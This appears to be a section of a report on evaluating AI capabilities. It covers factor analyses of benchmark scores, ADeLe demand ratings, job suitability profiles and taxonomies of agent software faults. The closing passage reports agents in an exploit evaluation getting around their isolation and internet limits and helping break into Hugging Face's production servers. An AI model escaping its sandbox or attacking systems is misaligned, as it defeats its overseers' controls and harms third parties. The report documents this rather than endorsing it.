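*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 GPT-3-era models on 27 tasks. The researchers found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance, and named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. The fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples produced much the same three groups.

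Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Their most useful result for pooling is that models with this training tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single general ability could not explain both correlations. However, the models differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the tuning caused either difference.

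Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models from a public leaderboard. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they first assigned the benchmarks to abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get this grouping to fit the scores acceptably. A statistical model with two factors did fit. One factor, of the kind psychologists call a general factor, loaded heavily on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

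Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used language models to name each factor after the tasks that loaded on it most. The names include long-document comprehension, specialised domain knowledge, numerical and factual precision, and graduate-level reasoning. They found all eight factors again after leaving out a random 30% of the models.

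Some of the eight factors are much weaker than others. The task with the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" has a loading of 0.38, so the factor explains only 14% of the variance on that task, and its name describes a small part of what the task measures. The factors also fit newer models less well. Maimon and colleagues estimated the factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The error was three to four times as high as for the earlier models. They interpret this as the newer models moving within the same set of skills, but a change in the skills themselves could also have raised the error.

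Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, later analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including science questions, competition mathematics, programming and customer service. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) to 0.94 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The factor's reported share of variance is 75%, which is the average of the ten squared loadings.

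Kearns used far more models but a narrower set of tasks, analyzing the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. In the standard version of the analysis, one of them accounted for 72% of the variance the puzzles shared.

### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Models | Tasks | Choice of number | Factors | Largest share |
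|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tasks | Comparison of models set out in advance | 2 | 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of variance | 8 | Not stated |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 | 72% of shared variance |

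The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement, because a factor can appear only if several benchmarks share it. Burnell and colleagues included four next-word prediction tasks, which formed their own factor. The ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis include no such tasks, so no language modelling factor could appear. Those benchmarks are also mostly text problems. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave picture puzzles to ten models, accuracy hardly correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09), but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

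The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are sampled. A sample that runs from very small to very large models will usually show a strong one, since the large models do better at nearly everything. Among models of similar size and age, differences in scores would depend more on what their developers had trained them for, and the general factor would probably be weaker.

Different methods can give different results from the same scores. An analyst who has found several factors can rotate them, which means replacing them with mixtures that fit the data equally well but are easier to name. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated, which tends to spread a general factor across the others so that it no longer appears separately. Burnell and colleagues allowed correlated factors and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 between them, so their three factors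 are compatible with a moderate underlying general ability.

The choice of method can greatly change which factors an analysis finds. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, staying near the level of guessing, then rising steeply, then levelling off near 100%, but the standard analysis assumes straight lines. When Kearns converted the scores for the same models and puzzles to a scale on which the S-curve becomes straight, the factor with 72% of the shared variance was replaced by three with 41%, 37% and 14%. An evaluator therefore can't infer the number of cognitive functions from the number of factors.

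### How much of the general factor is size

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values set during training). His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Each ability depends on the logarithm of size plus a remainder, so two models of the same size can still differ. Each converted benchmark score depends on the abilities plus its own remainder, which covers peculiarities of the benchmark, such as confusing wording, separately from the abilities.

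Model size accounts for some of the correlation between puzzles, as the average fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score that size alone would predict. Most of the correlation remained, perhaps because parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in their training data. The remaining correlation may also reflect a general ability separate from scale, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

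The structured model split the shared variance into factors of 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had appeared only because size was left out. However, the split was almost identical when he converted the scores without including size, so the conversion seems to be responsible for the split. The three large factors also still correlated with size. Including size improved the two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but made the fit itself slightly worse.

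Kearns also tested whether abilities estimated from some puzzles predict scores on another. He left out one kind of puzzle at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the missing puzzle to learn how its scores depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
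| Principal components, which don't separate out each benchmark's peculiarities | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 puzzles, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from a single puzzle, on which both methods did badly. The evidence that the structured model predicts better than size is stronger, because it had the lower error on all 19 puzzles. Scores on other tasks evidently contain information about performance on a new task that size doesn't.

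In a similar test, Maimon and colleagues gave the missing task to 12 models and predicted the other models' scores on it. Predicted and actual scores had correlations above 0.85 for tasks that resembled the others, but the errors were larger for tasks that did not.

Both methods can estimate a model's missing score on a benchmark if other models have been scored on it. They wouldn't work for the invoice job from the start of this report, because no model has been tested on that job.

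### Differences between models and differences within one

Even if one factor explains 75% of the variance, functions may still be useful to an evaluator who knows a model's overall level. Factor analysis describes differences between models, whereas functions distinguish between the steps or items that a single model faces.

The invented table has a stronger general factor than any found in these studies, yet every model in it fails at planning four to five times as often as at reading. Model R, for instance, fails on 6% of reading items and 30% of planning items. An employer might have two jobs for Model R, each with four steps that must all succeed.

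| Job | Predicted success by function | Predicted success from R's average score (82%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three readings, one plan | 0.94³ × 0.70 = 58% | 0.82⁴ = 45% |
| One reading, three plans | 0.94 × 0.70³ = 32% | 0.82⁴ = 45% |

The average score gives the same prediction for both jobs, although R is nearly twice as likely to complete the first. A factor analysis could not have revealed this, because its first step rescales every column to a mean of 0, which removes the difference between reading and planning. If every model's score on Trips fell by 20 points, R's planning failures on that benchmark would rise from 30% to 50%, but all the correlations and loadings would stay the same.

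The rearranged table has two factors instead of one, but the average failure rates for reading and planning are unchanged. The number of factors therefore doesn't indicate how far apart the failure rates of two functions are.

A gap between scores on two real benchmarks is harder to interpret because one may have more demanding items, and researchers have to rate those demands separately. Keeping the task fixed is more informative. Haznitrama and colleagues did this with a game in which a model opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, with a record of all earlier moves in its context. They described the boxes in text in one version and showed them as a picture in another.

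Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 out of 1 on the harder text version and 0.005 on the same game in pictures. Its errors also differed. With text, it reopened boxes it had already found empty about 12 times in 78 guesses, but never named a box that didn't exist. With pictures, it named a nonexistent box in about 83 of 144 guesses. Haznitrama and colleagues treat reopening empty boxes as a failure to keep track of the game, and naming nonexistent ones as a failure of basic reading. Under the five functions, these would probably be failures of understanding and detection, although a model that saw the right box and wrote the wrong coordinates would have failed at action execution. A single value for the model's general ability couldn't have predicted which kind of error would dominate in each version.

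### What would count against the function labels

Correlations between benchmark scores across models can still provide evidence against function categories. Psychologists require tests that supposedly measure the same quality to correlate with each other (convergent validity) and to correlate less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). By this standard, two reading benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with planning benchmarks. If they don't, the label "reading" explains nothing about how the models differ beyond what their overall level already explains.

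The labels in the original invented table fail this test, because pairs with the same label have an average correlation of 0.94 and pairs with different labels average 0.95. If a model is unusually good at Receipts for its overall level, an evaluator has no reason to expect the same on Charts. Keeping a separate reading record for each model would therefore be wasted effort. The evaluator could instead combine the model's overall level with the typical gap between reading and planning, taking that gap from any of the five models. This works only if the two reading benchmarks have similar failure rates, as they do in the table.

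The evidence from real benchmarks is mixed. In Burnell and colleagues' data, correlations were generally strongest between tasks that one of the researchers, a cognitive scientist, had assigned to the same ability, but there were clear exceptions. He labelled a task about recognising toxic comments as comprehension, but it loaded at 0.83 on the reasoning factor and only 0.11 on comprehension. A question-answering task he labelled as commonsense reasoning loaded at 0.80 on comprehension and only 0.10 on reasoning.

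The names that people give to abilities evidently predict some of the correlations between scores, but an evaluator can't assume that any particular name will. Kearns found a correlation of 0.93 between two puzzles that both involve looking up attributes in a list, well above the average of 0.64. However, Ilić and Gignac could not fit human abilities to their data, and Maimon and colleagues found that two tests of whether one sentence supports another loaded on different factors.

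None of these researchers tested the five functions of IDHEAS, and most of their benchmarks require several functions in every item. A fairer test would use at least two quite different tasks to isolate each function, like the running totals and plan-only cases described earlier. The analyst would subtract the effect of scale from every score before comparing the correlations, because scale could otherwise raise all the correlations and hide any difference between labels.

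It would also take many models. With 29 models, an observed correlation of 0.56, the average in Burnell and colleagues' data, is consistent with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.77. Adding near-copies of the same model wouldn't help much. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Kearns kept almost the entire leaderboard, so his 4,395 models amount to far fewer independent observations.

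## Predicting results on new tasks from the abilities they demand

Factor analysis needs scores from many models, and the categories it finds can change with the models. An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing the categories first, rating how much of each ability a test item requires, and finding the level at which a single model starts to fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 benchmarks in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. The paper is the closest existing attempt to reuse results across benchmarks, because it rates items from a law exam and a chemistry test on the same scales, so results on both can help predict results on a third benchmark.

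In the first version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain the idea with an example. A system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The task requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2, so the system will probably fail. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite, since the system's abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands average 1.25.

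### Rating the items

The method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 rubrics, each a written guide to rating one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge: atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or on the internet) and volume (how long a competent person would need for it). A separate rating from 0 to 100, unguessability, records how hard the answer is to guess.

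Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. The rubric describes every level and gives three example items for each. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues wanted about one person in 10 to be able to solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They have not calibrated the scales against human results, and one of their examples doesn't fit this rule. In the Sally–Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest the task may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most children can do it by the time they start school.

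GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and then met to settle larger disagreements. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. The human raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.83 before they met. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. An r_WG of 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 of a level, by the usual formula with six possible levels. The ratings are good enough to separate easy items from hard ones, but a one-level difference on a single item means little.

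The items are also cleaner than real work. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and removed about 27% of them, mostly because GPT-4o judged them faulty or ambiguous or because two models disagreed about whether an answer was correct. This was sensible for testing the method, but an employer can't discard ambiguous work, such as an unclear invoice.

### From success curves to abilities

The next step is to run a model on all the items and plot its success rate against the demand level, separately for each scale. Zhou and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each plot:

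success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability. When the demand equals the ability, the probability of success is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should solve about half of the items at that level, and its success rate should fall as the demand rises.

Its average accuracy on the items behind that curve was 62%. Adding many more copies of the level 5 items would lower the average to below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each level or the ability. This makes an ability easier to reuse than a benchmark score, which depends on how many hard items the benchmark contains.

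Few items make only one kind of demand, so each curve leaves out items rated higher on another scale. At level 3, the natural science curve includes only items rated 3 for natural science and no higher than 3 on any other scale. Across all levels, that curve uses 3,785 of the 16,108 items. But an item rated 3 for both natural science and logical reasoning can still appear in both curves, and failing it lowers the estimates of both abilities, whereas IDHEAS would assign the failure to one function.

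Zhou and colleagues say that a model's abilities don't depend on which other models or tasks are in the study. This is true of the other models, since each profile uses only one model's results, but less true of the tasks. They acknowledge in the supplement that their rule for including items makes the curves depend on which demands often occur together in their collection. For example, if most of the hard science items also required hard logic, a model with poor logic would appear to know less science than it does.

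The 15 models they tested are now old. Six came from OpenAI, and the newest of these was the December 2024 version of o1. Five were Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models from Meta, and four were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. Even so, the best of them had some estimated abilities above 5, the top of the scale, although few items were at that level and none were above it. These estimates are extrapolations and depend partly on an artificial data point, zero success at level 20, which has half the total weight in each curve fit.

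The profiles differed in which abilities were strongest as well as in overall level, and a single overall level would have hidden this. Larger models mainly had higher levels of knowledge, while models that write out their reasoning did better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds rests on only about 300 items.

Zhou and colleagues also obtained nearly the same profiles from a smaller set of items, which they made mostly by removing items with the same demands as others. *Scales++* (2025) similarly uses demand ratings to choose smaller test sets.

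### Predictions for new tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues describe a formula that predicts success by comparing abilities with demands, as in the four-ability example, but they recommend a trained predictor. For each model, they train a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from an item's 19 ratings. The predictor's accuracy is therefore evidence that the ratings capture what makes items hard. It is weaker evidence for the ability profiles, which the predictor doesn't use.

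They compared it with two predictors that work from the question's text. One represents the text as the average of its words' embeddings (standard numerical representations). The other is a small Llama model that they trained further for this purpose.

The table shows two measures for each predictor. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to one that it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

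| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | Below 0.75 | Below 0.72 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than the Llama model does, though they are better calibrated. They do better than the Llama model when the predictor's training included no items from the task or benchmark being predicted. The upper limits in the last row follow from Zhou and colleagues' statement that the two text-based predictors declined much more than the one using ratings. Zhou and colleagues think the text-based predictors had learned features of particular benchmarks that are useless elsewhere.

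This is the best evidence so far that results from some benchmarks can help predict results on another, but an employer could make only limited use of it, partly because the benchmarks vary greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o solved 27% of the items in ChemLLMBench and 99% in Date Arithmetic. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. That would help an employer decide whether to use the agent to match invoices, but not which invoices to check by hand.

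Mistakes in opposite directions may also cancel out in the calibration error. A predictor that was 10 points too optimistic about one benchmark and 10 points too pessimistic about another could still have a low error across both. So an error of 0.04 on new benchmarks doesn't mean that the predicted success rate for one new job will be within four points of the actual rate.

On new benchmarks, AUROC fell most for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Current models are more like the reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in their data, since the benchmarks covered different combinations of demands and contained few items hard enough for the best models. They expect wider coverage to restore the accuracy but have not tested this.

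### How finely to divide the abilities

An evaluator who wants to pool results needs to know how many categories to use. Too many categories leave little data in each, while too few group together items that fail for different reasons.

Zhou and colleagues tried reducing the 19 ratings to 11 by merging related scales. For example, they combined the five kinds of knowledge into one scale, and logical and quantitative reasoning into another. In the first version of the paper, they report that the 11 broader ratings predicted success comparably well, and that even the six most informative of the original ratings did. In the published version, however, they say that none of the subsets and rival taxonomies they tried came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

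The two statements are hard to reconcile, although the later one covers explanation as well as prediction. The result for six ratings is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the six after seeing which ones the predictor relied on most. Still, fewer ratings could plausibly be enough for prediction, because ratings on different scales often rise together. Abstraction, for example, has correlations above 0.8 with two other scales, so removing one of the three loses little information. Having fewer ratings would be a greater loss for an evaluator who wants to know why a model failed, because a single knowledge scale can't show that the model knows enough chemistry but too little law.

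The content of the categories seems to matter more than their number. Zhou and colleagues also tested two taxonomies with six categories each. One groups tasks by kind of work, such as summarising or information retrieval. The other is Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions by level, from recalling facts to evaluating arguments. Both predicted success less well than the demand ratings. This is mildly encouraging for a scheme with as few as five functions, if the evaluator also records how demanding each task is.

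Another objection is that the rubrics draw on research into human and animal cognition as well as AI, and categories from human psychology may not suit machines. Zhou and colleagues reply that they don't assume abilities go together in models as they do in people. They treat two abilities as separate if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one but not the other. This is a reasonable way to describe tasks, and the predictions for new benchmarks suggest the descriptions are useful. But it doesn't establish that a model has a corresponding ability that works the same way in every task that requires it.

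Zhou and colleagues go further and say that comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives a causal explanation of failure. A demand above the model's ability is a good first guess at the cause, but to confirm it, an evaluator would have to lower only that demand and rerun the item, as in the experiments that replaced a diagram with a caption.

### What benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests the ability it claims to test. Zhou and colleagues required the items' ratings for that ability to average at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1 so that the items vary in how much of it they demand. They also required the average rating for every other ability to be below 2.

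No benchmark did well on both requirements. Only 5 of the 20 met the first requirement for any of the abilities they claimed to test.

| Benchmark | What it claims to test | Demands that met the first requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TempReason | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
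| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information |

MedCalcBench shows most clearly how grouping failures by benchmark can mislead. Its items differ mainly in how hard it is to find the relevant details in a patient's record. An evaluator who recorded every failure on it as a failure of medical reasoning would probably misclassify many failures to detect those details as failures of understanding. The picture puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus led to the same mistake.

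The first requirement is strict, though. A logic test whose items all demanded level 3 logic would fail it for lack of variation, even though nobody could pass the test without logic. It would give a usable failure rate for logic at level 3 but no information about level 2 or level 4. So the 15 benchmarks that failed may still use the abilities in their labels. But the results do show that the labels are a poor basis for pooling, because they don't indicate how much of the ability an item demands or what else it demands.

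The ratings can also explain scores that seem to contradict each other. One of the small DeepSeek models solved 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 13.3% of the harder version of OlymMATH. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands level 2, while the hard OlymMATH problems demand 4 or 5 on several scales. Averaging the two scores under the label "mathematical reasoning" would give 52%, which is far from both.

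### From test items to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for employers in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Three of the five researchers had also worked on ADeLe, so the paper extends the earlier study and is not an independent check of it.

The researchers began with 18 abilities of their own, chosen for general work and including several kinds of memory. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated about 19,500 items from existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities (attention and inhibitory control, and remembering to do something later) because the two models' ratings had almost no correlation. They merged the other 16 into eight because many of the demands usually occurred together, which can make abilities impossible to separate with the available items even if they are distinct in principle.

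An item may require several abilities, so Prunty and colleagues also had to decide how much a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. This choice matters a lot in the earlier example, where the system's abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and the task's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The task uses only the second and third abilities. The system is 2 levels short on the second and has 3 to spare on the third, so its margins are −2 and 3. The table uses the same S-shaped curve as before, with a steepness of 1, to convert margins to probabilities.

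| How the margins combine | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Strengths fully offset weaknesses (average margin, 0.5) | 62% |
| Soft minimum (−1.3) | 21% |
| Only the weakest ability counts (−2) | 12% |
| Each ability must succeed separately, as in IDHEAS (12% × 95%) | 11% |

Prunty and colleagues chose the soft minimum, which gives most of the weight to the weakest ability:

soft minimum = −ln(average of e^(−margin)) = −ln((e² + e⁻³) ÷ 2) = −1.3

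They based this choice on a test with 20 synthetic agents. They gave each agent a known set of abilities, simulated its answers, and checked whether their method could recover the abilities from the answers alone. With the soft minimum, the correlation between true and recovered values averaged 0.84 and was at least 0.76 for every ability. With a version that let strengths fully offset weaknesses, the average was 0.79 and the lowest correlation for any ability was 0.61.

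The test also showed that one agent's answers can be used to estimate the shape of its profile but hardly anything about its overall level, because a more capable agent and an easier test produce the same results. The correlation for the overall level was 0.12 when each agent had its own baseline and 0.98 when all the agents shared one. With a shared baseline, however, an agent's estimated level depends partly on which other agents are in the study.

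Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to analyse them. The test shows that the method works if real tasks combine abilities by the soft minimum, but it doesn't show whether they do.

They then profiled six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. All six had roughly the same pattern, with high levels of factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and low levels of planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest planning level, at 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

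The systems solved 57% of the items that required practical reasoning and 59% of those that required factual knowledge, even though their average levels on the two abilities were 1.22 and 5.59. The gap in levels therefore doesn't show that they are much worse at practical reasoning. The statistical model divides the credit for each success among several abilities, and the three weakest were particularly hard to separate. Prunty and colleagues also say that level 4 of one ability isn't equivalent to level 4 of another, so it is safer to compare levels between systems than between abilities.

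To find out what jobs require, researchers surveyed employees in six fields, including warehouse work, data work and customer service, and kept 410 responses. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they chose five abilities and divided 100 points among them. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures received the most points for nearly every activity. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities (on a logarithmic scale), weighted by these points.

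Prunty and colleagues point out that these scores don't show whether a system reaches the level an activity demands. Suppose a system has level 5.6 in factual knowledge and 2.0 in planning, and an activity gives the two equal weight. The suitability score is 3.8 whether the activity requires planning at level 1, which the system can manage, or at level 4, which it probably can't. They therefore recommend the scores only for choosing which uses to pilot.

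They would have preferred to rate the work with the same rubrics as the test items, but most jobs have no collection of sample tasks to rate. Matching invoices to delivery notes may be an exception. A company with a few hundred past examples could have a model rate them, then use a predictor like the one in ADeLe to estimate how many the agent would match correctly. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on whether the benchmarks used to build the predictor made similar demands.

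### A model as the rater

It is somewhat circular to have a language model rate how hard items are and then use those ratings to evaluate language models. In ADeLe, GPT-4o rated the items, flagged the faulty ones, helped grade the answers, and was one of the 15 models tested.

Prunty and colleagues reply that a rater applies rubrics written by people and isn't judging its own ability. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3. It agreed with the human raters almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83 compared with 0.86), and its ratings predicted success about as well. So the results don't depend on GPT-4o, though a small Llama model did worse at both matching the human raters and predicting success.

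GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. This may be because Zhou and colleagues removed items when the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers, which left it with unusually clear results. Its ratings are a less likely reason. GPT-4o may have rated items as hard when it would find them hard itself, but it was also the most predictable model for the two text-based predictors, which didn't use those ratings.

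The predictions for new benchmarks are the best reply to the objection, because ratings that reflected only the rater's quirks would not help predict another model's results. But all the models learned from similar text and may find the same things hard, so a rating could still predict failure well without measuring the ability it names. For example, a rater might give any question that looks difficult a high score for logical reasoning. Comparing the ratings with many human results would help, but the check with five researchers was too small for that.

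Agreement between raters also depends on the measure used. In the study by Prunty and colleagues, the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items for every ability the researchers kept, but the correlation between the ratings was as low as 0.38 for one ability. If nearly all the items are at level 1 or 2, two raters will rarely differ by more than one level, even when they disagree about which items are harder.

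### Abilities and functions

A function in IDHEAS is a stage of work that has to succeed, while an ability in ADeLe is something a system can have more or less of. A single function may draw on several abilities. For example, to understand why a pump has stopped, an operator needs knowledge, logical reasoning and a sense of which information is relevant. Logical reasoning is also useful for decisionmaking, so one ability can serve more than one function.

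Some ADeLe scales roughly match an IDHEAS function. Attention and scanning is close to detection, and modelling other minds is part of coordination. But ADeLe has no scale for planning or for carrying out a plan, and IDHEAS has no function for knowledge. ADeLe's atypicality scale resembles scenario familiarity, and its demand levels resemble task complexity. Scenario familiarity and task complexity are two of the three context factors that set the base failure rate in IDHEAS-ECA, so ADeLe might be most useful for deciding which failure rates are similar enough to pool.

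The two methods also produce different numbers. IDHEAS combines the failure rates of individual functions. ADeLe learns from results on whole items and predicts success on whole items, so nobody has to find the failed function in a transcript, but its predictions don't provide a failure rate for detection or any other function. This difference doesn't settle whether pooling evidence by function would predict results on new tasks better.

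The most serious limitation for agents is that nearly all the evidence comes from single questions. Zhou and colleagues used only text items and left out tasks that required long answers or had several correct answers. They acknowledge that tasks for agents may need better automatic grading, and they invite others to add scales for agents and for propensities (what a system tends to do).

The volume scale covers part of the difference between a question and an agent's run. Ten simple additions are more likely to contain a mistake than one, although none requires more mathematics, and the scale measures that extra difficulty separately from quantitative reasoning. However, an agent also reads the results of its own actions, may copy its earlier mistakes, and can sometimes notice and correct them. Its actions can change what later steps demand, so a rating made before the run can't fully describe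 those demands. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file at step 3 faces a different task at step 4 from one that opened the right file.

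## Field reports of software faults, incidents and unwanted goals

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers set the task and decided in advance what counted as failure. Reports from people who build and run agents include failures that none of the five functions covers, such as faults in the software around the model and cases where an agent competently does something its operator did not want.

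### Faults in agent software

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied 40 open-source projects for building agents. They collected closed problem reports and accepted code changes from GitHub and used GPT-4.1 to remove those that did not concern a bug. From the remaining 13,602, they drew a random sample of 385, in proportion to the type of project. Two of the researchers read every item and met after each batch of 25 to settle unclear cases. They identified 34 fault types in four groups. The counts sum to 370, which leaves out 15 of the sampled items.

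| Group | Faults | Largest category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) | A wrong file path in the model's settings |
| Context and memory | 67 | Input interpretation (59) | Files with Cyrillic names would not download |
| Tooling, integration and actuation | 62 | Resource interaction (21) | A badly configured database broke a search |
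| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment (72) | File paths were too long for installation |

Some of these labels sound like cognitive functions, but the examples are ordinary software bugs. "Input interpretation" mostly means that a program could not parse or validate some data. An evaluator who grouped faults by label would count 59 of these as failures of understanding, although none involved a model misunderstanding anything.

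The symptoms can mislead in the same way. In 24 cases, developers saw an agent behave strangely, for example by repeating steps or losing track of the conversation. Shah and colleagues traced 12 of these to how the software stored and updated the run's state. In another project, a wrong setting made the whole sequence run several times, with duplicate tool calls. In a transcript, this could look like an agent repeating a finished step, the most common failure mode Cemri and colleagues found.

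The sample favours problems that developers could fix by changing code, and a model's bad reasoning seldom leads to such a fix. The sample therefore doesn't show that half of all strange behaviour comes from software. The figures are also shares of failures rather than failure rates, because nobody counted how often the software ran without a fault.

Shah and colleagues also asked 145 people who build agents to rate how relevant each fault type was in practice, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.97, and about 84% of respondents said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. Faults in calling tools and in monitoring runs got some of the highest relevance ratings, even though they account for only 16 of the 370 faults.

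One respondent wanted to distinguish syntactic failures, where an output breaks a required format, from semantic failures, where it is well formed but wrong. An agent that reports success when its code doesn't compile has failed semantically. The distinction would help an evaluator because the five functions mostly describe semantic failures.

A format failure can be the fault of either the model or the software around it. If the instructions asked for a date as 2026-07-08 and the model wrote "8 July", the model failed at action execution. If the model followed its instructions but the parser expected something else, the fault is in the harness. The evaluator needs to see the instructions to tell which. The question would come up often, since mismatched data formats caused 28% of the faults with a recorded cause, though not all of those mismatches involved a model's output.

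Several respondents asked for a category covering coordination between agents. The taxonomy has a "system coordination" category, but its six faults concern timing, such as parallel outputs that merge in the wrong order. The respondents meant agents that misread each other's messages or pass on false assumptions, which is much closer to coordination in IDHEAS.

### Keeping harness faults out of a failure rate

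Suppose an agent answers one question about each of 1,000 contracts. The harness cuts off the 50 longest before the relevant clause, and the agent gets all 50 wrong. It reads the other 950 in full and misinterprets 19 of them, or 2%.

A coder who files all 69 failures under understanding will record a rate of 6.9%. Anyone who applies that rate to a harness that delivers whole contracts will predict more than three times as many failures as actually occur. If the developer later fixes the truncation, the agent's understanding will seem to have improved greatly, even though the model hasn't changed.

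As with the puzzles that models misread, the evaluator also has to remove the 50 shortened contracts from the number of opportunities. Leaving them in makes little difference here, but it would have halved the apparent failure rate if the harness had shortened half the contracts.

The truncation still matters to an employer who plans to use this harness. The evaluator can include its 5% rate when estimating the failure rate for the whole task, which is again 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9%. Keeping the two rates separate lets the evaluator replace the 5% when the harness changes and keep the 2%.

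An agent can share the blame for a harness fault. If a contract was cut off mid-sentence and the agent answered anyway, the agent missed a cue, which is a detection failure. But some software errors leave no cue. Shah and colleagues describe a database tool that failed to report errors when deleting data. An agent using it would have good reason to believe the data was gone even when a deletion had failed.

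### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether agents can exploit a given software weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, and hundreds helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

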